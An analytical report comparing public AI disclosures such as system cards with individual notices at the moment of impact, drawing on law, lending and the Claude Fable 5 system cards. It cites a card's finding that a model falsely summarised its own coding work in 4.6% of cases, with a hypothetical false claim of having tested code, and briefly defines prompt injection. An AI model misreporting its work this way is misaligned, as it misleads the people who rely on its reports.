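# Public AI Disclosures and Notice at the Moment of Impact

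## Two kinds of disclosure and what it takes for one to replace the other

Disclosure is the release of information by an organisation that holds it, whether required by law or voluntary. Food companies print the fat content on packets, and listed companies publish their accounts. AI developers publish documents about a model or the whole firm. A system card, for example, describes a released model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Other rules require organisations to inform an individual when a system affects that person. A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the main reasons.

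A developer writes a public document once, while a personal notice has to be sent in every case. There is some reason to doubt that the document can replace the notices, convenient as that would be. In comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on AI accountability, researchers at Berkeley wrote that long model cards and system cards matter but are "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities", a remark that appears in the notes to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024). This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and checking it requires a clearer account of what disclosure is supposed to do and for whom.

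### Aggregate and situated disclosure

Aggregate disclosure is information about a model, product or company as a whole. Anyone can read it, but it doesn't cover any individual's case. Situated disclosure is information that a particular person receives at or near the moment of impact, which is when a system's output (such as a refusal, a recommendation or an answer they act on) changes something for them. The two differ in four ways.

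| | Aggregate disclosure | Situated disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Anyone who looks for it | The person whom the system affects |
| When | On the publisher's schedule, such as a model's release or a yearly report | At or near the moment of impact |
| About what | Average performance, general risks, policies | This output, this person's data, the reasons in this case |
| What the receiver can do | Compare products, invest, investigate, regulate | Accept or decline, correct a fact, appeal |

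A disclosure can have some of these features without the others. Since 1998 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window. The grade is aggregate, since it covers the whole restaurant and is the same for every passer-by, but it is posted where people decide whether to eat. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a taxonomy of the explanatory labels and buttons inside social media apps, likewise treats a label's placement, its specificity and the actions it offers users as separate properties.

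Neither term is standard. The general word, transparency, is too overloaded to state a policy aim, as Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. Several older distinctions partly overlap with this one. Computer scientists separate global explanation, which describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, from local explanation, which describes why it produced one output. Different readers want different kinds. *XAI Clinic Abstract* (2022), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, expects public advocates to care more about a model and its limits as a whole than about a single decision. But global and local describe only an explanation's content, so even a good local explanation may sit in an engineer's log where the applicant never sees it.

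Lawyers also distinguish notice before a decision (a system will assess you) from notice after it (here is the result and why). These differ in timing, and both can be situated if they reach the person. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) draw a distinction closer to this section's in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, where they find two approaches in the EU's data protection regulation. Its individual rights are meant to provide "legibility", so that a person can understand the system deciding about them, while its systemic tools provide expert oversight of the whole system.

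"Targeted transparency" comes from *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of American disclosure laws. It means mandatory public disclosure of standardised, comparable and disaggregated facts about specific products or practices, for a defined public purpose. The book distinguishes it from warnings, which give an instruction without the underlying facts, and from right-to-know laws, which open up institutions without aiming at any particular choice. Most targeted transparency is aggregate in content, but its designers worry a great deal about when and where people will see the information, so the theory is useful for comparing the two kinds of disclosure.

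### What disclosure is for

Some disclosure exists to inform a choice, such as which car to buy or whether to rely on a chatbot's answer. Some exists so that a person can correct an error, which requires seeing the false fact. A person contesting a decision needs to see the reasoning, because the facts may all be right and the dispute may be over how the decider weighed them. They also need somebody with authority to reverse the outcome. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) takes up a similar point by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, that the right a person holds largely determines what they must be able to see. Someone with a right of correction needs to see errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors that went into the decision.

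Disclosure can also reveal a pattern across many decisions. Since 1975, US law has required mortgage lenders to publish data on their lending, and Congress strengthened the rules in 1989 and 1992 to make banks report loans by the race, gender and income of borrowers in each area. *Full Disclosure* identifies community groups and regulators as the main users of these data. A neighbourhood group can use the tables to see which kinds of borrowers a bank is turning down, although a rejected borrower learns little from them about that one refusal.

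Disclosure's remaining job is to deter bad conduct, which may not require many readers. The law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker interviewed 20 mutual fund professionals about how they produce the documents that funds must give investors. The interviewees readily admitted that few ordinary investors read a prospectus. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), a summary of the study on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the duty to write one gives fund lawyers the authority to rein in a portfolio manager who strays from the published strategy, and that the annual update requires the fund to compare its practice with what it has disclosed. The interviewees, many of them lawyers, make disclosures for a living and have some interest in thinking the work worthwhile. The study also doesn't measure whether investors end up better off. The mechanism is still plausible, but Lytton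 and Tucker say it works only if the regulator's enforcement remains credible and shareholder lawsuits remain possible.

The two kinds of disclosure need to give different facts to different readers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that asking what to disclose, to whom and when is more helpful than asking whether to disclose.

### The action cycle

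Publishing a fact does not by itself change anything. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe the route from publication to improvement as an action cycle with six parts:

1. A law sets up a transparency system.
2. The system brings out new information.
3. Users notice the information and weigh it.
4. Users act differently.
5. The discloser notices the change and works out what it means.
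6. The discloser responds.

They mainly argue that the cycle works only if information becomes "embedded" twice, first in the routines users already follow to make decisions, and then, through users' responses, in the discloser's own decision-making routines. On each side, this depends on whether the information helps people get what they want, fits the way they normally make the decision, and is easy to understand. They also distinguish effects from effectiveness. If shoppers read food labels and switch to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has had an effect but has not achieved its aim of reducing heart disease.

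Car rollover ratings are an example of this cycle. After accidents involving Firestone tyres and Ford Explorers killed 271 people, Congress in 2000 required ratings of how likely each model was to roll over, which regulators summarised as one to five stars. In 2001, thirty models earned only one or two stars and one earned four. By 2005, only one model had as few as two stars and twenty-four had four. We can't credit all of this change to buyers comparing cars, because the accidents had drawn national attention and the rule putting the stars on showroom stickers took effect only in 2007, after most of the improvement. Carmakers were probably responding in part to sales they expected to lose. Fung and colleagues observe the same anticipation among manufacturers that promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures.

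The cycle can stop at many points. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work have had little impact, partly because workers who read them can rarely change jobs or persuade a manager to change the chemical. Hospital report cards reach patients who have already asked their doctor where to go, or who arrive in an emergency and cannot choose. A carmaker may understand why its sales have fallen and still need three or four years to redesign the car.

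The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades, which this literature often cites as a success, now looks less secure. An early study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result does not hold with better data and methods. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended it in a reply, but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles is statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California, which is the more natural comparison. The steps of the cycle are still a good list of what has to happen, but the grades are weaker evidence than they once seemed that well-placed information produces the final result.

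### A test of substitution

One disclosure can replace another if it serves the same purposes, so that a regulator or company could drop the other without loss. The action cycle suggests testing this by picking one purpose of a personal notice and checking whether every step toward it would still happen with only the public document. When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant learns something and disputes the decision, and the lender looks again. Four conditions must hold for the public document to support these steps.

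- **Right content.** The document contains the fact that the job requires, at the level of detail the job requires.
- **Right time.** The fact arrives while someone can still use it, before the purchase or before the deadline for an appeal.
- **Right reader.** It reaches someone who has a reason to look and can understand it. Heald, a scholar of government transparency whose work Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, summarise, describes openness without such a reader as merely nominal.
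- **Power to act.** The reader can choose differently, or can make somebody reconsider.

Some experimental evidence supports the last of these. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance* reports a review by Stephen Kosack and Archon Fung of 16 experiments with transparency in development projects. They judged 11 successful, and success was more likely where people could turn to competing providers or where officials were willing to act. This is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the workplace chemicals case.

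When a condition isn't met, an intermediary may be able to supply what is missing. Journalists and consumer groups translate technical tables, a doctor can raise a drug's risks at the right appointment, and a regulator has power that a customer lacks. Some scholars think such intermediaries are indispensable. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Intermediaries help much less when the missing element is content, because they can't extract a fact that the document doesn't contain. If they get the fact from somewhere else, they are no longer relying on the document.

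The same public document may be able to replace notice at the moment of impact for some purposes but not others. Deterrence is the easiest purpose for it to serve, since the prospect of a hostile reader may be enough, and correcting one person's record is probably the hardest.

### 300,000 refusals

Suppose a lender refuses 300,000 applicants in a year and truthfully publishes that 2% of its refusals are wrongful, meaning that it would have approved the loan if it had got the facts right. That is 6,000 wrongful refusals. All 300,000 applicants can learn from the published figure that there is a 1 in 50 chance the lender wronged them, but none can tell whether it did. If they all appealed to find out, 294,000 of the appeals would be groundless.

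The lender may not know who the 6,000 are either. An auditor who rechecks 3,000 randomly chosen files and finds 60 mistakes has a good estimate of the error rate but has identified only 60 of the people, leaving about 5,940 unknown.

Now one of them opens a notice that gives a default on an earlier loan as the reason for refusal. The applicant has never defaulted on anything, so they immediately know what the lender got wrong. The notice shows the lender's record to the one person who already knows whether it is true. The published rate fails on content here, because a journalist or consumer group couldn't identify the error from the 2% figure any more than the applicant could. An ombudsman could find the error, but only by checking the lender's files.

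The notice also has limits, because it exposes only mistakes that the applicant can recognise. If the lender's software undercounts irregular earnings, a notice citing "insufficient income" may look correct to a freelancer whom the lender should have approved.

Substitution fails in the other direction too. Split the same refusals into two groups:

| | Refusals | Wrongful rate | Wrongful refusals |
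|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 |
| Group B | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 2% | 6,000 |

Group A has a third of the refusals but two thirds of the mistakes, so a refusal in group A is four times as likely to be wrong as one in the other group. A wrongly refused applicant in each group could receive an identical notice, citing the same default that never happened. Both could get the error fixed, but neither could learn from the notice that the lender makes such errors far more often in one group, because finding that out requires comparing many cases.

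The gap doesn't show in the overall 2% either, so an aggregate figure is not enough. The lender would have to publish the rate for each group, which Cofone and Strandburg call an error profile. They propose that a strong disparity create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut. They would not treat the disparity as proof of illegal discrimination. *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* similarly includes explanations about groups as a separate layer, alongside general information about the algorithm.

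An intermediary could in principle detect the gap between the groups' error rates by collecting enough notices. With 100 randomly chosen refusals from each group, the expected result is four wrongful refusals in one group and one in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 500 from each, the expected result is 20 and 5, a difference of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the people who send their notices to a campaign group are not a random sample, and someone would have to establish whether each of the 1,000 refusals was wrongful, which the notice alone often won't show.

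## The arguments over relying on public documents

A lender that stops sending notices leaves wrongly refused applicants without an explanation, and one that stops publishing group figures hides any gap between groups. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about which loss is worse and how to prevent it. Some want to focus on oversight of whole systems, because individuals can rarely oversee these systems themselves. Others argue that decision-makers owe each person reasons. Sceptics think both kinds of disclosure mostly fail, and a fourth group sees them as layers of one system. Most of the central works appeared before system cards became common, and they deal with loans, benefits and jobs. Hardly anyone in this debate defends relying on system cards specifically, and some arguments that seem to favour public documents actually support something else.

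### Oversight of whole systems

Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, many commentators hoped it would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. (Lawyers argued for years over whether it does, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a ruling by the EU's top court as late as February 2025.) Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned that such a right would probably disappoint. They compare it to online consent, where users tick a box without reading the privacy policy and the law treats the tick as an informed choice. They expect explanations to fail in a similar way because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them, and they call the likely result a "transparency fallacy".

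They have some historical support. EU law had contained a right against decisions made solely by machine since 1995, and few people used it. This is weak evidence about explanations, though, because the old right covered few decisions and did not expressly include an explanation.

Their argument about patterns is better. In 2013 the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney searched two websites for 2,184 names associated with different races and recorded the adverts Google's system delivered. On one site, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. Someone searching for their own name would have seen only their result, and no explanation of that advert would have revealed the difference.

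Edwards and Veale also point out that victims often want something other than an explanation. Mario Costeja González, whose lawsuit established the EU's right to be forgotten, wanted Google to stop showing an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid, and had no apparent interest in why the page ranked so high. Edwards and Veale accept, however, that an explanation can help someone overturn the refusal of a loan or benefit.

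Edwards and Veale would rather use other parts of the GDPR. An organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must assess its impact beforehand. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the organisation must consult the national regulator, which can ban the system. Fines for breaking the regulation can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Edwards and Veale also favour certification schemes and more power for regulators and campaign groups to review a system as a whole. They acknowledge that regulators are short of money and technical staff, that earlier privacy seals had a poor record, and that compulsory assessments could turn into form-filling.

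Edwards and Veale argue for inspection, and publication plays only a small part in their argument. An impact assessment can go to a regulator with the power to stop the system, whereas a system card goes to whoever reads it. Their argument doesn't support a company that publishes a thorough system card but drops its notices.

Oversight of whole systems probably also depends on individual complaints more than Edwards and Veale's argument allows. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on contesting decisions by government AI, points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. An inspector may easily miss a faulty rule that cuts off a few hundred claimants, and one of them is likely to notice it first. Edwards and Veale's 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, firmly kept individual rights among the available tools, while asking for more attention to agencies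 that act on users' behalf.

### Reasons for each person

In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) made an early case for protecting individuals when American states were handing welfare decisions to software. She starts from the constitutional rule that government agencies must give people notice and a chance to be heard. Automation weakened both protections. Programmers changed the rules, often unintentionally, when they turned them into code. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody could review the decisions properly. Poor notices discouraged some people from asking for a hearing, and those who got one faced officials inclined to believe the computer.

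American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing costs against benefits, under a test from the 1976 case Mathews v. Eldridge. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to work out why a program cut off a $4,000 benefit. That looks excessive for one claimant, but reasonable if the same coding mistake has affected 500 people and $2 million is at stake. Citron argues that the test works badly in such cases, because the cost of deciphering the program is high and fixed while the benefit builds up over many cases. The same calculation supports some aggregate disclosure, since one accurate public account of how the program works could serve all 500 claimants.

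Citron's remedies address both the system as a whole and individual decisions. As Edwards and Veale summarise them, systems should keep audit trails and notify people when automation played a part in a decision, hearing officers should explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output, and agencies should regularly test for bias and error. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) propose the same combination for firms that score people. Regulators would test the scores, and individuals could challenge decisions based on them.

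In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral argument for this right, based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". That includes having a say in the rules, planning around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because nobody will tell him the rules or the charge. The interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

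Vredenburgh doesn't think that audits and other evidence of unfairness are an adequate substitute. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. They could have the same evidence and see nothing wrong with it, because they wouldn't know why the employer considered the test relevant.

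However, Vredenburgh's right requires little information about the individual case. Explanations tailored to each person would cost too much, while general ones might be useless to a layperson. Vredenburgh therefore proposes a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free experts to help people use it. For example, an Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program would record A$1,000 for every fortnight and might treat benefits claimed while out of work as overpayments. Once campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

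Aggregate disclosure succeeded here in its content, because the description of the general method contained the fact that people needed. But they also knew when they had worked, and they had learned from a debt notice that the program had calculated a debt for them. Publicity about income averaging would have done little for someone who didn't know they had a debt to dispute. It also helped that the error could be explained in one sentence, which is rarely true of errors in a large machine-learning model.

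Some laboratory evidence favours explanations built around a person's own question. In a 1987 experiment cited by Edwards and Veale, such explanations helped users complete tasks far better than explanations of the whole model, even though both contained the same amount of information. The task was a computer-assisted search, which is very different from appealing against a refused benefit.

The kind of explanation matters too. Computer scientists often favour counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, such as another £3,000 of income. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far these help people contest a decision. They are useful to someone who means to reapply, but less so to someone who thinks the income threshold itself is unfair, because they give no reason for the threshold.

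*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) shifts the emphasis from explaining decisions to challenging them. It argues for an individual right to contest decisions, in addition to the systemic controls that recent American proposals had largely focused on. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) warns that this right may become meaningless for people who can't get the information they need. It also questions whether decision-makers should automate decisions when they can't properly support challenges to them.

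The most serious recent objection comes from Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation helps people defend their interests only if it reflects the true basis of the decision and someone else can check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. For instance, a company choosing its first head of research might choose worse if it had to set checkable criteria in advance. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't justify a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular settings. The objection has less force for welfare benefits, where the law sets the criteria beforehand, than for senior hiring.

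### Scepticism about all disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful methods of regulation. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, firms present them well, and people read, understand and use them. In practice the documents are too long, and there are too many of them. Simplifying a form helps little when the decision itself is complicated. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws anyway, because such laws cost the state almost nothing and offend few people.

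Ben-Shahar and Schneider are wary of any single replacement, but their critique supports rules on conduct. For example, a legislature that objects to lenders using a certain factor could ban its use instead of making lenders disclose it. Elanor Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) takes a compatible view and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) cite research in which the amount of information about data collection overwhelmed users, who then disregarded it. They are also uneasy about the usual remedy, improving public understanding of AI, because at worst it leaves individual users to do the scrutiny themselves.

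In *Seeing Without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that an algorithmic system consists of people and institutions as well as code. Looking inside the model therefore reveals only part of the system, and even a fully open model might escape control. Edwards and Veale describe the consequences for individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and judge its significance, and then learn that they have little power to change anything. This applies to a system card at least as much as to a personal notice, although a notice with a right of appeal gives its reader some power.

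Conduct rules don't remove the need for information, though. A law against refusing loans on false data achieves little unless applicants can see the data. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that when information comes out and nobody acts on it, the fault is in the system of accountability, not in transparency. That defence is a little too easy, since a disclosure law has to work with existing institutions. Still, many of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples are documents that people receive before a choice, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, when they may not want to read much. Someone who has just been refused a loan has a stronger motive to read and only one decision to understand.

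### Two layers of one system

In *Binary Governance*, Margot Kaminski (2019) identifies three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithms, and thinks that no single approach can meet them all. The first is the practical one of preventing error and bias. The second is dignity, since people may object to a machine deciding about them even when it decides correctly. The third is whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Systemic controls suit the practical concern, while dignity and legitimacy call for individual rights as well. Kaminski therefore wants both, but expects them to conflict at times. For example, a company might be franker with a regulator if it knew that its answers would never reach a claimant's lawyer.

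Kaminski and Malgieri see the GDPR's impact assessment as the link between public disclosures and notice to the person affected. To assess a system before using it, an organisation has to work out what the system does, what could go wrong and for whom. It can then draw on that work when it explains a single decision. For example, a clerk can't tell a claimant why a program marked a claim as suspicious unless somebody has already recorded what makes the program do so.

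In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. The consequences for wrongly accused families included bankruptcy and the removal of thousands of children into foster care. According to Busuioc and colleagues, officials told victims who tried to challenge the system that they couldn't access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

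However, layering doesn't show that the supporting document has to be public. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders may never see the document behind a good notice.

The main weakness of the layered approach is that the same organisation may write every layer. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original documents, from communication, in which an organisation describes what it has kept back. They warn that explanations are open to manipulation when no outsider can check them, and that the originals may come to seem redundant once explanations exist. A misleading assessment could also lead to a misleading notice that agrees with it. Busuioc and colleagues therefore insist on access to the underlying documents. Their argument supports public documents, but they mean detailed records and datasets rather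 than reports that companies write about themselves.

Groups may need more than individual notice. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems, which would let people challenge a pattern that no individual notice reveals.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle, for example, whether a wrongly refused applicant deserves an explanation even if it turns out to be useless. But much of it is about what people and institutions do.

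Relying on public documents makes most sense if intermediaries read them and pass on what matters. Busuioc and colleagues accept that citizens can rarely hold institutions to account directly, and expect journalists, experts and campaign groups to act as "fire alarms" on their behalf. Publicity served this purpose in the Australian case, but Behm had to depend on a friend and a father. Experts can also misread the information they are given. Larsson and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted visual explanations of models too much and missed cases where the models went wrong.

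It matters just as much whether people use the notices they receive. Low use would favour Edwards and Veale or the sceptics, but the rate alone can mislead. Even if only 1% of the lender's refused applicants appealed, or 3,000 people, the notices would have worked fairly well if most of them came from the 6,000 with a genuine grievance. If they were a random selection, only about 60 would have a grievance. Edwards and Veale worry that the people most inclined to ask for explanations may be those with unusual circumstances, whom current methods are most likely to fail. They knew of no research on this.

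The case for layering depends heavily on whether a notice can be accurate without upstream documents. Experience with public benefits suggests that it often can't. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, describes systems that cut off benefits without explanation and lacked the audit trails that could have helped people find out why. A simple points-based credit score is easier to explain, because the lender can read the reasons from the applicant's result. Explaining a refusal is harder when the lender buys a complex model from a developer, because the lender may be able to explain the refusal only as well as the developer has explained the model. The applicant has no way of knowing how well the developer has done that.

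## System cards for AI models: what they say and who reads them

Developers usually explain their models to lenders and other buyers in a published document. The standard form is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed in 2019. They intended it as a one- or two-page record that would accompany each trained model and describe what the model was for, how the developer had tested it and where it performed badly.

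"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers break results down by group. One of its examples is a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it labelled other people as smiling. A similar breakdown of errors revealed the gap between the two groups of loan applicants. A camera maker choosing between programs could find this information on the model card in a minute or two.

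Many developers adopted the format but filled it in unevenly. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers there tended to complete the section on training but neglect the one on environmental impact and the one on evaluation, which an outsider would need most.

### From one page to 319

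OpenAI used the name "system card" for the documents it published with the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and with GPT-4 in 2023. A commercial chatbot consists of a model plus filters, instructions and monitoring, and a system card is supposed to cover how these parts work together. A chatbot has no single task, so it has no single error rate to break down by age or sex. Developers instead report the results of a long series of tests, many of which concern severe misuse, such as help with building weapons.

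The documents grew as developers found more to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour the developer didn't intend, such as deception. It also included an assessment of the model's welfare. By June 2026, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide for software engineers. At two minutes a page, the card would take more than ten hours to read. Anthropic then published a card for the next version on September 1 and another in November.

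The November card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has stronger safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, refers readers to the card for detailed safety results. The card's first five parts are as follows, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a walk-through that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) published two days after the release.

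| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | How Anthropic trained the model |
| 2 | Tests under Anthropic's safety framework, including biological threats and the risks of a model acting autonomously, with a report by the outside evaluator METR |
| 3 | Cybersecurity |
| 4 | Safeguards and responses to harmful requests |
| 5 | Safety when the model works as an agent, including its use in influence campaigns and its resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) |

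The card also has a welfare assessment. In the June card, alignment, welfare and performance on benchmarks took up parts six to eight.

Most of these parts help regulators, security teams, rival developers and safety researchers judge whether Anthropic should have released the model and under what controls. Some laws now require developers to publish this kind of material for those readers. Very little in the list concerns a person who has received a bad answer.

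Mowshowitz, a good example of an intermediary, has read many such cards and summarises what is new in each one for readers who will never open the original. Mowshowitz also questions some of what developers say, and in one heading accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about one of the autonomy risks. A developer that expects such scrutiny has some reason to be careful about what it writes, which is the deterrent effect that Lytton and Tucker described in mutual funds. However, a reader who concentrates on what is new may miss an old problem that the developer has carried over from card to card.

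### A failure rate and the person it happens to

Digital Applied cites the June card's finding (page 155) that the model gave a dishonest summary of its own coding work in 4.6% of cases. Programmers increasingly hand a whole task to a model and read only the summary, so a false one can do real damage.

Suppose a small company asks the model to change its invoicing software. The model reports that it has tested the change when it hasn't, and the next morning 200 customers get the wrong bill. The owner goes to the model's system card to find out what happened. If they read as far as page 155, they learn that the model sometimes misreports its work and that Anthropic knew this. But to find out whether the summary they relied on was false, which test the model skipped, and which line of code to fix, they need the log of that session.

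The figure is more useful to the company before the mistake. If the company plans to give the model 500 tasks, it could expect about 23 dishonest summaries, assuming its tasks resemble the ones Anthropic used. That might persuade it to run the tests itself every time or to choose a different model. But to find the false summaries afterwards, it would have to recheck all 500 tasks, as with the loan refusals.

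The system card is therefore useful for choosing a model but not for repairing a particular failure, such as the invoicing error. Anthropic couldn't have solved this by writing a longer card, because the error hadn't happened yet. A warning next to the model's answer would be better timed, but a general reminder that the model makes mistakes still wouldn't identify this error.

The people who received the wrong bills are even less likely to read the card. They may not know that the company used AI, and they have no reason to look up a card for a model they have never heard of. The original model card was meant for people who were going to use the model. Customers, claimants and job applicants mostly depend on the deployer to read a model's card and act on it.

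### Who the documents serve

The best evidence about the readers of system cards comes from similar documents. Australian government agencies must publish statements about how they use AI and who oversees it. In *AI Transparency*, Bano and Zowghi (2026) examined 92 of these statements and sorted the people with an interest in a system by how much risk they bear, how much control they have over decisions, how involved they are and what they need to know. For instance, a manager who runs a benefits system would have plenty of control, while a claimant would have almost none and a great deal at risk. Bano and Zowghi then used a scoring guide based on the government's criteria to assess how well both the rules and the statements served each group.

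Most agencies followed the rules, and they consistently met the criteria that serve people with a lot of control over the system. But fewer criteria addressed the needs of people who face high risk and have little control, and agencies met those with less substance. Bano and Zowghi call the result a "transparency illusion", in which a compliant document passes for transparency.

They assessed documents and didn't test whether real claimants could use them. Deciding which criterion serves which reader also takes some judgement. The finding still matters for system cards. An Australian agency knows what it uses AI for and roughly whom its decisions affect. The developer of a general-purpose model usually knows neither, so it is less able to write for the people affected, even if it wants to.

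The Australian rules are also partly at fault. An agency that followed them perfectly would still have written more for its own managers than for claimants, so fixing this would require rewriting the criteria rather than enforcing them more strictly.

Intermediaries have doubts too. In 2024 Anna Kawakami and colleagues published interviews with 19 people from government, law and civil society about model cards and similar documents. The participants thought the documents were valuable, but many worried about the longer-term effects on people outside the technology companies. Kawakami and colleagues conclude that the documents could inadvertently shift power between industry, government and civil society in ways that make users harder to protect. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary, the technical details often didn't match the decisions these readers had to make, the documents were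 unclear about what the risks would mean in the real world, and readers had few chances to evaluate them.

Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and the participants were giving opinions. But the argument for public documents relies on people like them. If a lawyer who works on AI policy can't connect a model card to a decision, that lawyer will probably struggle to explain the card to a client.

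#### A short card against a full report

Some of the trouble could be bad design, which a shorter document might fix. To test this, Bogucka and colleagues designed a plain-language card using suggestions from three focus groups with 12 participants in total. The card lists a system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act, followed by its benefits, its risks, what the developer has done about those risks, and where to report a problem. They compared the card with a full impact assessment report in an online study of 235 people, who included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public selected to match the US population by age, sex and race.

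Each participant used either the card or the report to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In every group, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The better emails suggest that the card, though shorter, still gave readers what they needed for the task. Participants also strongly preferred the card, especially members of the public.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants the public to have a say before an organisation adopts a system, but it is weaker evidence about people the system has already harmed. The participants were debating a proposal, which calls for general facts about benefits and risks, and none of them had to work out whether a particular decision about them was wrong. The researchers were also testing a card they had designed themselves.

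The card's space for reporting channels may be its best feature for a person with a complaint, because it tells them whom to contact. This gives them some power to act, which most public documents don't. The experiment didn't cover whether anyone answers.

In an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, cited by Bogucka and colleagues, people without technical training found longer model cards harder to understand than shorter ones, but the shorter cards slightly reduced their trust in the AI. That might be a reasonable reaction to having less evidence. The result suggests that a developer who replaces a 319-page card with a one-page summary shouldn't expect every reader to be happier. It would be sensible to keep both, with the long version for people like Mowshowitz.

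#### What developers leave out

Good design can't make up for information that a developer doesn't publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall in the average doesn't measure how much individual developers changed.

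Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release and with what effect. The last gap matters most for this report, because even if a developer describes every test it ran before release, readers will still know little about what went wrong for the people who then used the model.

The index measures only what developers publish, so a company could score well with documents that nobody reads.

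### A limit that users could not see

The strongest evidence for system cards comes from a problem that users could hardly have discovered through ordinary use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a limit on requests about developing frontier language models, such as requests for help with training systems or chip design. It added the limit because it didn't want to speed up the work of rivals willing to break its terms of service. Users could see when the model's limits on cybersecurity and biology took effect, but Anthropic wrote in the system card that the safeguards on frontier model development "will not be visible to the user".

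The passage quickly reached a wider audience. In the *System Card* thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a reader quoted it 52 minutes after someone posted the link to the card.

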